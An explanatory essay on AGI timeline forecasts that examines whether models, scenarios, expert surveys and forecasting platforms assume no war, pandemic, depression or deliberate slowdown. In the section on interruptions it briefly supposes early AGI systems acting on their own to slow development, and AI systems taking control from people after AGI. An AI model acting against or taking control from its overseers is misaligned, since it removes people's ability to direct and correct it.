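# Conditional and unconditional AGI forecasts, and the assumption that no catastrophe intervenes

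## What it means for an AGI forecast to be conditional

An AGI forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as people, will arrive. Researchers make these forecasts with mathematical models, by surveying experts, and by pooling the guesses of thousands of people online. Some forecasts are unconditional, meaning they account for events such as wars and bans that could delay or prevent AGI, while others are conditional on no such event happening. People often quote the two kinds side by side as if they were comparable.

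On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this milestone they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. About 1,900 people on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, had estimated when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Their combined median in the second half of 2026 was 8 November 2030.

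The two dates are forecasts of different things, so the second is not simply a more cautious version of the first. Some of the gap surely comes from the milestones, since an AI that can take over AI research is narrower than a general one. But the two forecasts also treat a slowdown differently. Suppose governments agreed in 2027 to halt frontier AI for five years. Metaculus forecasters who had put a high probability on 2028 would lose points, because the answer to their question depends on what happens in the world. Lifland and colleagues would be neither right nor wrong, because they made no prediction about a world with such a halt.

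### A forecast as a curve

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many possible arrival dates rather than a single year. Adding up the probability from today onwards produces a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each date. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve for the Metaculus question passes 25% in late March 2028, 50% in November 2030 and 75% in October 2036. The first gap is about two years and seven months, and the second is almost six years. Most AGI forecasts are lopsided like this, because AGI cannot arrive before today and could arrive arbitrarily late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, includes a forecast that is far more lopsided. Lifland gave an automated coder, an earlier milestone on the way to AGI, a 10% chance of arriving by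 June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, but his forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

The long right-hand tail of an AGI forecast would include many of the scenarios in which something goes wrong. A forecaster who leaves those scenarios out will draw a shorter tail, even with the same beliefs about the technology.

### Conditional and unconditional

An unconditional forecast gives probabilities for when a milestone will arrive, allowing for anything that might happen first. A forecast is conditional if its probabilities assume that some stated condition holds.

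A forecast can be conditional on anything. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend building more forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. They argue that an official who hears only "20%" can't tell whether anything they do would change that probability.

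The condition discussed here is the no-catastrophe assumption, which is that no major war, pandemic, economic collapse or deliberate halt disrupts AI development. An interruption is any event that the assumption excludes. Forecasters sometimes adopt only part of it. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed no deliberate slowdown but didn't mention events such as a war over Taiwan.

To see how the two kinds of forecast relate, write *T* for the date on which the milestone arrives and *C* for the condition that no interruption occurs. Then for any date *t*:

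$$P(T \le t) = P(C)\,P(T \le t \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(T \le t \mid \text{not } C)$$

The unconditional probability is an average over the worlds where the condition holds and the worlds where it fails, weighted by how likely each is. A conditional forecast supplies only one of the quantities on the right, the chance of arrival by *t* given *C*. Readers cannot work out from that number alone how likely an interruption is or how AI would fare after one. If interruptions slow AI down, as one would normally expect, the unconditional curve runs below the conditional one and its median falls later, by an amount that depends on the two missing quantities.

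Sometimes one writer makes both kinds of forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) responded to the November forecast by putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, with no condition attached. In the next sentence he added a condition, writing that he would be surprised if "we do nothing to slow down" and still see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028. He also wrote that AI companies or governments might pace or pause development, which would lengthen timelines. His 2027 figure is lower than that of Lifland and colleagues, but it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement is about the technology and how much, if any, is about the chance of a pause.

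### What counts as an interruption

Interruptions fall into three groups, and a condition can easily cover one group and miss another.

The first consists of shocks from outside AI, chiefly war, pandemic and depression. These can set AI research back even if nobody intends to harm it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) explains in detail how this could happen. Its demanding milestone is AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, working at scale by 2043. This needs enormous numbers of advanced chips, and as of 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing. Even a quick and bloodless Chinese invasion could stop Taiwan's chip factories, because they depend on a constant supply of foreign materials, spare parts and software. Moving production elsewhere would take years. A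 severe pandemic would disrupt the same supply chains, and a depression would cut investment in new factories and data centres.

The second group is deliberate slowdowns, in which governments or companies choose to go slower. These range from a short delay at one company to an international ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of the single year its authors otherwise expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give two precedents for a looser kind of restraint, nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s, which people invented and then held back from using fully. They also raise the stranger possibility that early AGI systems will themselves warn people to slow down, or act to slow things down.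 If the systems acted rather than only warning people, the slowdown would no longer be a human choice, so that case fits this group badly.

The third group, catastrophe caused by AI itself, is awkward to classify because it could come before or after AGI. If AI systems take control from people after AGI exists, that is a consequence of AGI and doesn't change its arrival date. But a weaker system might help someone engineer a devastating pandemic before AGI exists, which would be an interruption like any other. The size of this group therefore depends on the milestone being forecast. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until a system with given capabilities exists, the time until people can no longer change the outcome, and the time until AIs are visibly in charge. AI has fairly little opportunity to cause a disaster before the first superhuman AI researcher exists. It has a lot of opportunity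 before the milestone used by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, since AI far more dangerous than today's could exist for years before anyone can run it cheaply enough to do most of the world's work.

These groups are not independent of one another or of AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a world on its way to AGI to face more regulation, a higher risk of engineered pandemics (though a lower risk of natural ones) and a higher risk of war. They reason that a country which sees a rival about to make its exports and army obsolete has a motive to strike while it still can. Whether or not their numbers are accurate, they seem right that progress toward AGI makes an interruption more likely. Forecasters therefore can't take the chance of an interruption directly from the historical frequency of wars and plagues.

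### Delay and prevention

Some interruptions would delay AGI, and others would prevent it permanently. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that a war might "derail" AGI, they mean only that the war would delay it past 2043. A delay of a few years could be enough, because they think that if their milestone is reached by 2043, it will more likely than not be in the last five years of the period. A war that stayed limited, or that began when the work was nearly done, might not derail AGI in this sense.

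For a question with a deadline, it makes no difference whether AGI arrives after the deadline or never arrives. AGI in 2050 and no AGI ever both count as "not by 2043". The difference matters a lot for the full curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each date. A delay moves probability from earlier dates to later ones, and the curve still eventually reaches 100%. Extinction or a permanent ban removes probability from every date, so the curve levels off below 100%. If there is a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, the curve can't rise above 90%. If that chance were more than half, the forecast would have no median date.

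Forecasters on the big platforms seem to think almost entirely about how long AGI might be delayed, and hardly at all about whether it might never arrive. In 2025, the distribution for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 and an upper quartile of December 2041, with just 1.4% beyond 2199, the last year the question allows. That 1.4% has to cover both "never" and every date from 2200 onwards. Taken at face value, this means that the crowd saw hardly any chance of a permanent ban or human extinction before AGI. But the low figure may instead reflect how platforms reward forecasters.

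### Where the forecasts come from

Four kinds of source supply most of the dates that people quote.

A compute-centric model projects AI progress from trends in processing power, hardware spending and the amount of computation used to train AI systems. In August, Lifland and colleagues published a toy version beside their full model. It uses three inputs to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, estimated that AI was making software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that a twentyfold speedup would correspond to an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. None of the inputs accounts for wars or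 treaties, so the date assumes the trend continues undisturbed.

Modellers usually adjust such a model output by judgment to allow for what the model leaves out. The result is their final view, called an all-things-considered forecast. Despite the name, it may not account for the possibility of a halt. The August forecasts included these adjustments, and the group still described them as conditional on going "as fast as is technically feasible".

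A scenario is a detailed story about one way the future could go, not a probability distribution. In the best-known example, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow AI month by month towards superhuman systems and then give two endings, a race and a slowdown. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. One of them suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which is far from a best guess at the date.

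In an expert survey, researchers put the same questions to many specialists and combine the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth cumulative curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

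A forecasting platform is a website where anyone can enter a forecast on a precisely worded question. The site combines the entries into a community forecast, and once the answer is known, it scores each person on the probability they gave to what happened. Prediction markets are similar but use money, and traders treat a contract's price as a probability.

Model-based forecasts are generally conditional. The largest expert survey produced both conditional and unconditional forecasts, though surveys and platforms are commonly described as unconditional. In that survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence, and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." They gave no such instruction for a closely related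 question about automating every occupation.

Forecasts on platforms are harder to classify as conditional or unconditional. The Metaculus question has no condition in its title, and a delay to AGI caused by a war or a treaty would count like any other delay. But forecasters can be scored only if people and the platform still exist to settle the question. Someone who saw a 10% chance of extinction before AGI would therefore score better by spreading all of their probability over the outcomes in which the question can be settled than by reserving 10% for "never".

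## What models and scenarios assume will not happen

The models behind the best-known AGI dates leave out wars, pandemics and bans. The AI 2027 forecasters listed these exclusions in 2025. Earlier modellers mostly left readers to infer them from how the models work. In 2026, one leading group admitted that its members had disagreed about what they were excluding.

### Why the models have no place for a war

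Most of these models work out when an AI developer will be able to afford enough computation to train the AI in question. Write *R* for the number of arithmetic operations that training would take with the algorithms of some base year. Let *S(t)* be the dollars a developer will spend on its largest training run in year *t*, *H(t)* the number of operations that a dollar buys, and *A(t)* the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement since the base year. The milestone arrives in the first year in which

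$$S(t)\,H(t)\,A(t) \ge R$$

The modeller extrapolates *S*, *H* and *A* from past trends, puts a probability distribution on *R*, and reads off a distribution of dates.

In this model, a war could delay the milestone only by lowering a quantity on the left-hand side. The loss of Taiwan's chip factories would lower *H*, a depression would lower *S*, and a ban on large training runs would limit *S*. But all three quantities follow growth curves that the modeller set in advance, and no event in the model can change them. The output is therefore a conditional forecast, even if its author never states the condition.

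Models also leave out things that would bring AGI sooner, so a date that ignores catastrophes isn't necessarily too early. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* is unusually explicit about both kinds of omission. Hilton thinks AI could plausibly be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years around 2030 while still doing most white-collar jobs worse than people. He grants that a major catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown could prevent this, and that AI that speeds up AI research could hasten it, but he sets both possibilities aside.

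### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became the standard compute-centric forecast. Her milestone was transformative AI. She defined this in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were still "very much in flux".

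She estimated *R* by comparison with the human brain, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Her lowest estimate, about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, starts from the computation a brain performs while a child grows to adulthood. Her highest, about 10<sup>41</sup>, covers all the computation nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. She put 65% of her weight on three estimates in between, for training a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. On the other side of the inequality, she assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these gave a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and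 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

These are probabilities that the computation needed for transformative AI will be affordable, not that transformative AI will exist. Cotra asked in which year that computation might "become attainable for an AI development project", and in the interview she called affordability a "proxy" for arrival. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the model's output in the same narrow way. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, instead asks when training will be "cheap enough that we can expect someone to do it". If governments outlawed large training runs in 2045, that expectation would no longer hold, but the computation might be as affordable as ever, and Cotra's model would give the same answer.

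Cotra knew that the real date could be later than the date when the computation becomes affordable. In the interview, she said developers might have the computation but lack the data and training environments. According to Epoch AI, her report also mentioned regulation among the unforeseen bottlenecks that made her near-term probabilities too high. She thought her long-term probabilities were too low, because researchers would probably find other routes to the same end. None of this changed the model's numbers. Epoch AI lists "exogenous events that could hamper development" among the things the report ignores. The structure of the model therefore excluded such events, and Cotra mentioned regulation as a caveat without assigning it a probability.

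The omission was reasonable in 2020, as a rough calculation shows. At Cotra's rates, spending, hardware and algorithms together double about 1.3 times a year. Freezing all three for five years would delay the date as much as raising *R* about ninetyfold, or roughly two factors of ten. Cotra told AXRP that her distribution for *R* spanned about 22 factors of ten. A five-year halt hardly mattered next to that much doubt about the technology, but it matters far more once forecasters put most of their probability on the next year or two.

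Her curve reaches only 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% comes from cases where training needs more computation than anyone can afford this century. A reader could easily mistake this technical doubt for an allowance for catastrophe.

### Davidson's models and GATE

In 2021, Tom Davidson made a forecast for Open Philanthropy that used almost no information about how AI works. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort and computation went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI. His definition of AGI also requires the work to cost no more than it would if a human did it.

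He treated each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded. In the simplest version, if the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *X*, then after *n* failed years the chance in the next one is

$$\frac{1}{X+n}$$

Laplace's rule of succession sets the chance of AGI in the first year of research at 50%. After 64 years without success, it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson thought the 50% starting point was implausibly high. After comparing AGI with other technologies that scientists have deliberately tried to build, he preferred a first-year chance of around 1 in 300, which gives 4% by 2036. He then mixed in versions that count researchers' work or growth in computation, instead of years, as the trials. This raised his central estimate to about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

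Davidson wrote that his framework "only conditions on the inputs to AI R&D" and on the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. Whether this assumes no catastrophe depends on how the version of the model defines a trial. If each trial is a calendar year, a year of world war counts as much as any other year. If trials are researcher-years or increases in computation, a war would mean fewer trials, so the model can account for one, but Davidson expected the inputs to keep growing in line with recent trends.

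His method arguably also allows for some disruption without mentioning it. Scientists developed the technologies he used for comparison through wars and depressions, and the record includes any resulting delays. That would make his forecast less conditional than Cotra's. It would still not cover a treaty aimed at AI, since few of those technologies faced anything similar.

His later takeoff model, presented in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, went back to computation. He kept Cotra's basic comparison of falling training requirements with growing training runs, but replaced her steady exponentials with equations from growth economics, in which progress in hardware and algorithms depends on how much research goes into them. Epoch AI later built a similar model, GATE. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both models divide AI research into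 many tasks and let AI take over more of them as it improves, which speeds up the research.

These feedback loops made the curves respond to AI's own progress, but not to events outside AI. Manually cutting the research inputs in such a model would show how a war might shift the forecast date of AGI, but not how likely the war is.

These models are now mostly of historical interest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the current boom, but judges that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and says the current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Davidson's takeoff model originally gave 2040 for AGI. The AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computation and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected. GATE's median settings give 2034.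 So far, misjudged trends have moved these dates a good deal, and nobody has had to revise them for a war or a ban.

Forecasters have since largely moved from comparisons with the brain to extrapolating from what AI systems can already do. Their main measure is the time horizon, which is tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The switch gave modellers much better evidence about how far away AGI is, but a trend in time horizons, like a trend in chip prices, does not account for the possibility of a war.

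### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a separate numerical forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which states its exclusions explicitly. It predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. In the caption to their main chart, Lifland and Jurkovic assume that "no large-scale catastrophes happen (e.g., a solar flare, a pandemic, nuclear war)". They also assume no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains.

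They used two models. One extended METR's trend in time horizons. The other estimated when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, and added time for the skills those tasks leave out, such as handling very large codebases and working without automatic feedback. In describing the second model, they repeated the assumption about catastrophes and slowdowns but left out supply chains.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast included a gradual slowdown but not a sudden shock. They halved the growth rate of computation from 2029, because they doubted that companies could keep raising their spending so fast. They also slowed the growth of the research workforce if the milestone hadn't arrived by about 2028.

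But the same page also offers an "all-things-considered" forecast, which they describe as including outside influences "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". That seems hard to reconcile with assuming there will be no nuclear war, government slowdowns or supply chain trouble. The text supports two readings. They may have meant milder events, such as trade disputes that stop short of a significant disruption, or the caption's condition may have covered only the models and not the final view.

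If either Lifland's or Jurkovic's final forecast included an allowance for interruptions such as wars and slowdowns, it was probably small. Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. He later explained, in the AI Futures Project's account of its new model, that he had pushed his forecast later mainly to guard against unknown problems with the old one. There were such problems, and in May 2025 he revised both models, chiefly to take better account of diminishing returns to research. Their medians moved to 2029 and 2030, which closed nearly the whole gap for reasons unrelated to geopolitics. Jurkovic's adjustment was only one year, from 2027 to 2028.

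In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project calls major government intervention unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, and expects governments to consider "extreme moves" only after that. It has run more than 30 sessions of an exercise in which participants act out the arrival of AGI, starting from a world where one American company has just built a superhuman coder. In some sessions China invades Taiwan, and in a few a world war breaks out. On this view, the dangerous period starts at about the time the superhuman coder arrives, so excluding wars and bans hardly changes the forecast date for the coder but would change the dates for later milestones much more.

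Forecasts of those later milestones also depend on more conditions. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes that the computation used for training never increases after that. Its date for superintelligence therefore depends on an earlier forecast coming true in a particular month. The assumption about training computation makes the dates later, if anything, so the conditions don't all shift the dates in the same direction.

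Kokotajlo and colleagues described their goal for the scenario itself as "predictive accuracy", and their slowdown ending suggests that they thought a slowdown was possible. But they also included details that they thought unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story, and added that any specific guess about such goals would be unlikely. So the absence of a war from the plot is very weak evidence of how probable the writers thought one was.

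### The August 2026 clarification

In December 2025 the same group replaced both its models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, and it allows for computation to grow more slowly as developers run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. The forecasters again used their own judgment to adjust the model's output. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mostly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, and gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

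Neither of them mentioned war, depression or regulation among his main reasons. Kokotajlo's 6% is particularly hard to interpret. If it is unconditional, it would have to cover the worlds in which AGI proves technically very difficult and also those in which a catastrophe or a ban delays it by a quarter of a century. That would imply he is far more confident that nothing will go badly wrong than if the figure is conditional and covers only the technical difficulty.

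The next update, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons all concerned the technology. METR had improved its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had decided that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. The update attached no conditions to these dates.

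In an appendix from August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had "not been very clear" on whether they were predicting when milestones would actually appear or assuming the fastest possible progress. Their supplementary documents had implied that they were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't given it much thought, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make all future forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative, and edited the documents to match.

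Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this, but it makes their earlier forecasts difficult to use. For at least some of the period before August, some of the group's dates allowed for slowdowns and others didn't, and the group doesn't identify which were which. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from mid-2030 in April to January 2030 in August. If he had previously allowed for slowdowns, dropping that allowance would explain part of the change. If he hadn't, the whole change reflects his view of the technology. The August post also charts the group's AGI forecasts since 2021, and the early and latest points may rest on different assumptions about slowdowns.

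The clarification also means that the long tails of these forecasts do not include any government slowdown. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and lowered these to 60% and 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of a date after 2034, even if progress is as fast as feasible. Lifland's forecast, made under the same condition, left a 10% chance of a date after 2070. A forecaster who publishes a very wide range may be unsure how hard the technical problem is, and has not necessarily accounted for things going wrong in the world.

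The model did gain something like a variable for a slowdown at this point. Lifland and colleagues began to simulate the training of the leading AI system explicitly, which lets them estimate how late AGI would arrive if a policy reduced the computation available. The user has to supply the policy, and the model doesn't estimate how likely governments are to adopt it.

### The November 2026 forecasts

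Three months later the group moved its dates sharply. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

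They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of how well AI chooses and interprets experiments gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027. In August Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work and comes close to AGI as defined here, would arrive before 2028.

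Kokotajlo's August forecast and the November forecasts all assume no deliberate slowdown, so the shift between them reflects new evidence about the technology. It is unclear whether the shift between April and August does too. But the agreement among the methods is not evidence about whether progress will be interrupted, because all of them project recent progress forward. If a war closed the chip factories in early 2027, their forecasts would probably all be wrong.

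The forecasters hoped their condition would not hold. In the same post, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### What the different wordings exclude

Between April 2025 and November 2026, overlapping groups of forecasters used three conditions. The table compares how each condition applies to five events, based only on its wording.

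| Event | April 2025: no catastrophe, slowdown or supply disruption | August 2026: "as fast as is technically feasible" | November 2026: "no substantial deliberate slowdown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or a pandemic | Excluded by name | Unclear | Still possible |
| A blockade that cuts off Taiwan's chips | Excluded | Unclear | Still possible |
| A collapse in AI investment | Not mentioned | Unclear | Still possible |
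| A government halt | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A company delaying a model to make it safer | Excluded | Excluded, if read literally | Excluded only if substantial |

The August wording is the hardest to interpret. The only example Lifland and colleagues give of a departure from the fastest feasible progress is government intervention to slow down AI. A war might also count as a departure, or it might change what is feasible by destroying the chips needed to train large models. It is also unclear how much spending counts as feasible. Progress would presumably be faster if governments put their entire budgets into AI, which is physically possible, but the group doesn't mean that, because its model uses ordinary projections of investment and computation. In practice the phrase seems to mean something like "as fast as companies can go with the resources they are likely to have".

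Read literally, the condition also excludes ordinary commercial caution. A company that spends two extra months testing a model before using it internally is going slower than it could. Companies do this routinely, so on this reading the condition would fail almost at once, and the forecast would not describe the actual world. Caution is also hard to distinguish from a technical obstacle. Halstead suggested that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, could become the bottleneck for an automated coder. A company that holds back an AI because it can't trust the AI's work looks cautious from outside, but the obstacle is technical.

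The condition "no substantial deliberate slowdown" avoids most of these difficulties, because it permits small delays and separates people's choices from accidents. Taken literally, though, it requires the forecast to allow for war, pandemic and depression. The methods behind the November dates can't do that, so the forecasters would have had to adjust for such events by judgment. Unless they did, the forecast depends on both their stated condition and the assumption built into their models that nothing else interrupts the trend.

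## What surveys and forecasting platforms ask

Models leave out wars because their equations have no variable for them. Survey respondents can account for a war or a ban as easily as for a shortage of training data, so the dates they give may depend on whether the organisers tell them to do so. Since 2011, the organisers of the main expert surveys have usually told respondents to ignore such events, at least in the question that produced the headline date.

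### The conditions in the questionnaires

In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a conference held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Their milestone, a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, is very close to AGI as defined here. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Only 35 people replied, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt".

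Their condition rules out only a global catastrophe that stops progress altogether. Read literally, it left the 35 respondents to allow for a regional war that slowed chip production, and also for a treaty, which few people would call a catastrophe. Probably not many of them read it that closely.

From 2011, Alexander Kruel emailed a similar question to AI researchers for the community blog LessWrong. His later wording, in *interview series on risks from ai*, sets the most demanding condition of all: "Assuming beneficial political and economic development and that no global catastrophe halts progress". A forecaster must assume that politics and the economy go well and that the world avoids disaster. A long recession would break the condition, and so, arguably, would a ban. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the condition as "business as usual" in its summary, *Kruel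 AI Interviews*. This is weaker, because recessions are a normal part of business. AI Impacts counted 37 interviewees. The 20 who gave full numerical answers had medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

Kruel also interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He sent Legg the shorter Oxford wording, with a note explaining that it meant no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic development. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. At the end of 2011 he also published a forecast centred on 2028, assuming that nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. Both forecasts were conditional, but Legg's own condition was much looser than Kruel's and did not mention the economy or politics.

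For a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) wrote a new condition, telling respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They contacted about 550 people, including the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. The median dates were 2022, 2040 and 2075 for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom considered the Oxford question "quite similar" to theirs, so they presumably meant the two conditions to have the same effect. But the new condition excludes more, because it also rules out a war that badly damages science without stopping it, even if the war isn't global.

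Later organisers copied this sentence for more than a decade. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, which reproduces the survey of machine-learning researchers, has it word for word immediately before the question about high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the organisers had used "a question much like Müller and Bostrom's", with a stricter definition of the milestone. The sentence appears again in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and Grace and colleagues used it in 2023. Under this condition, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The questionnaires of 2012, 2016 and 2022 do not explain what would count as a major negative disruption.

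The most recent of these dates, October 2025, is when Grace and colleagues published the journal version of their paper, but their respondents had answered two years earlier.

In all three of the later surveys, the question about automating every occupation omitted the condition and went to a different group of respondents. The 50% dates were 2136, 2164 and 2116. Other differences between the questions could easily account for most of the gap between these dates and the 2061, 2060 and 2047 from the direct question, which included the condition. The omission may not have been deliberate, since AI Impacts took the direct question from Müller and Bostrom with its condition already attached and seems to have written the series of questions about occupations from scratch.

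*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of two groups and mentions the condition only in describing the first group's question. The first group had answered in 2016 and received the same definition and condition again. For the 49 people whose answers the researchers could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change too small to be statistically significant in such a small group. The second group, 289 new respondents, answered a question about an easier milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their 50% date was 2060.

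Researchers also tend to drop the condition when they summarise their results. The abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports, without the condition, that researchers give AI an even chance of beating people at every task within 45 years. Müller and Bostrom's abstract omits the condition too. Writers who rely on the abstracts then repeat the dates as unconditional predictions. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter from a survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives both expert dates without their condition, beside the public's much earlier forecast. The chapter gives no condition for the public's question either. By 2023 Grace and colleagues were more careful, introducing the main forecast in their abstract with "If science continues undisrupted".

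### Whether a ban counts as a disruption

It is unclear whether a government ban on large training runs in 2025 would have broken the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

A ban on AI research would disrupt scientific activity, so a respondent could reasonably assume that none occurs. But the phrase seems to be about science as a whole, and a ban on training large models would not affect most of physics and biology. The word "negative" is harder to interpret, because it might mean only that the disruption slows science down, or that the disruption is bad. Depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, between 38% and 51% of their respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some of those respondents would surely have welcomed a halt, so they might not have counted it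 as a negative disruption.

The sentence reads most naturally as describing outside events that disrupt science, such as a world war or the collapse of universities. It is unclear whether it also covers a deliberate slowdown, so it would be misleading to quote these dates as if the respondents had clearly agreed to ignore one. The organisers kept the 2012 wording in 2023 instead of clarifying it, even though, as Grace and colleagues note, that survey followed two widely signed open letters about AI safety and came when governments were starting to discuss regulation.

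Another instruction in the AI Impacts surveys, to "think feasibility, not adoption", excludes the effects of some government action from the forecasts for both milestones. For example, a law requiring hospitals to employ human surgeons would not change the date on which machines become able to operate better and more cheaply. The instructions for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, went further. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year "if they chose to", and respondents had to ignore whether the lab would choose to. These instructions exclude the effects of laws about using AI, but not those of a law that stops the research before anyone learns how to build the machine. The forecasts for full automation are therefore not fully unconditional, even though they lack the sentence about science.

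A depression severe enough to hurt science fits the sentence better, and the 2016 survey gives a rough measure of how much one might slow AI progress. AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that AI research had received half as much funding over the previous decade. The median answer was 40% less progress. For half as much researcher effort, it was 30% less. Each question had between 59 and 71 respondents, who were judging the past rather than the future. Still, if halving funding for a decade reduces progress by 40%, it delays later progress by about four years.

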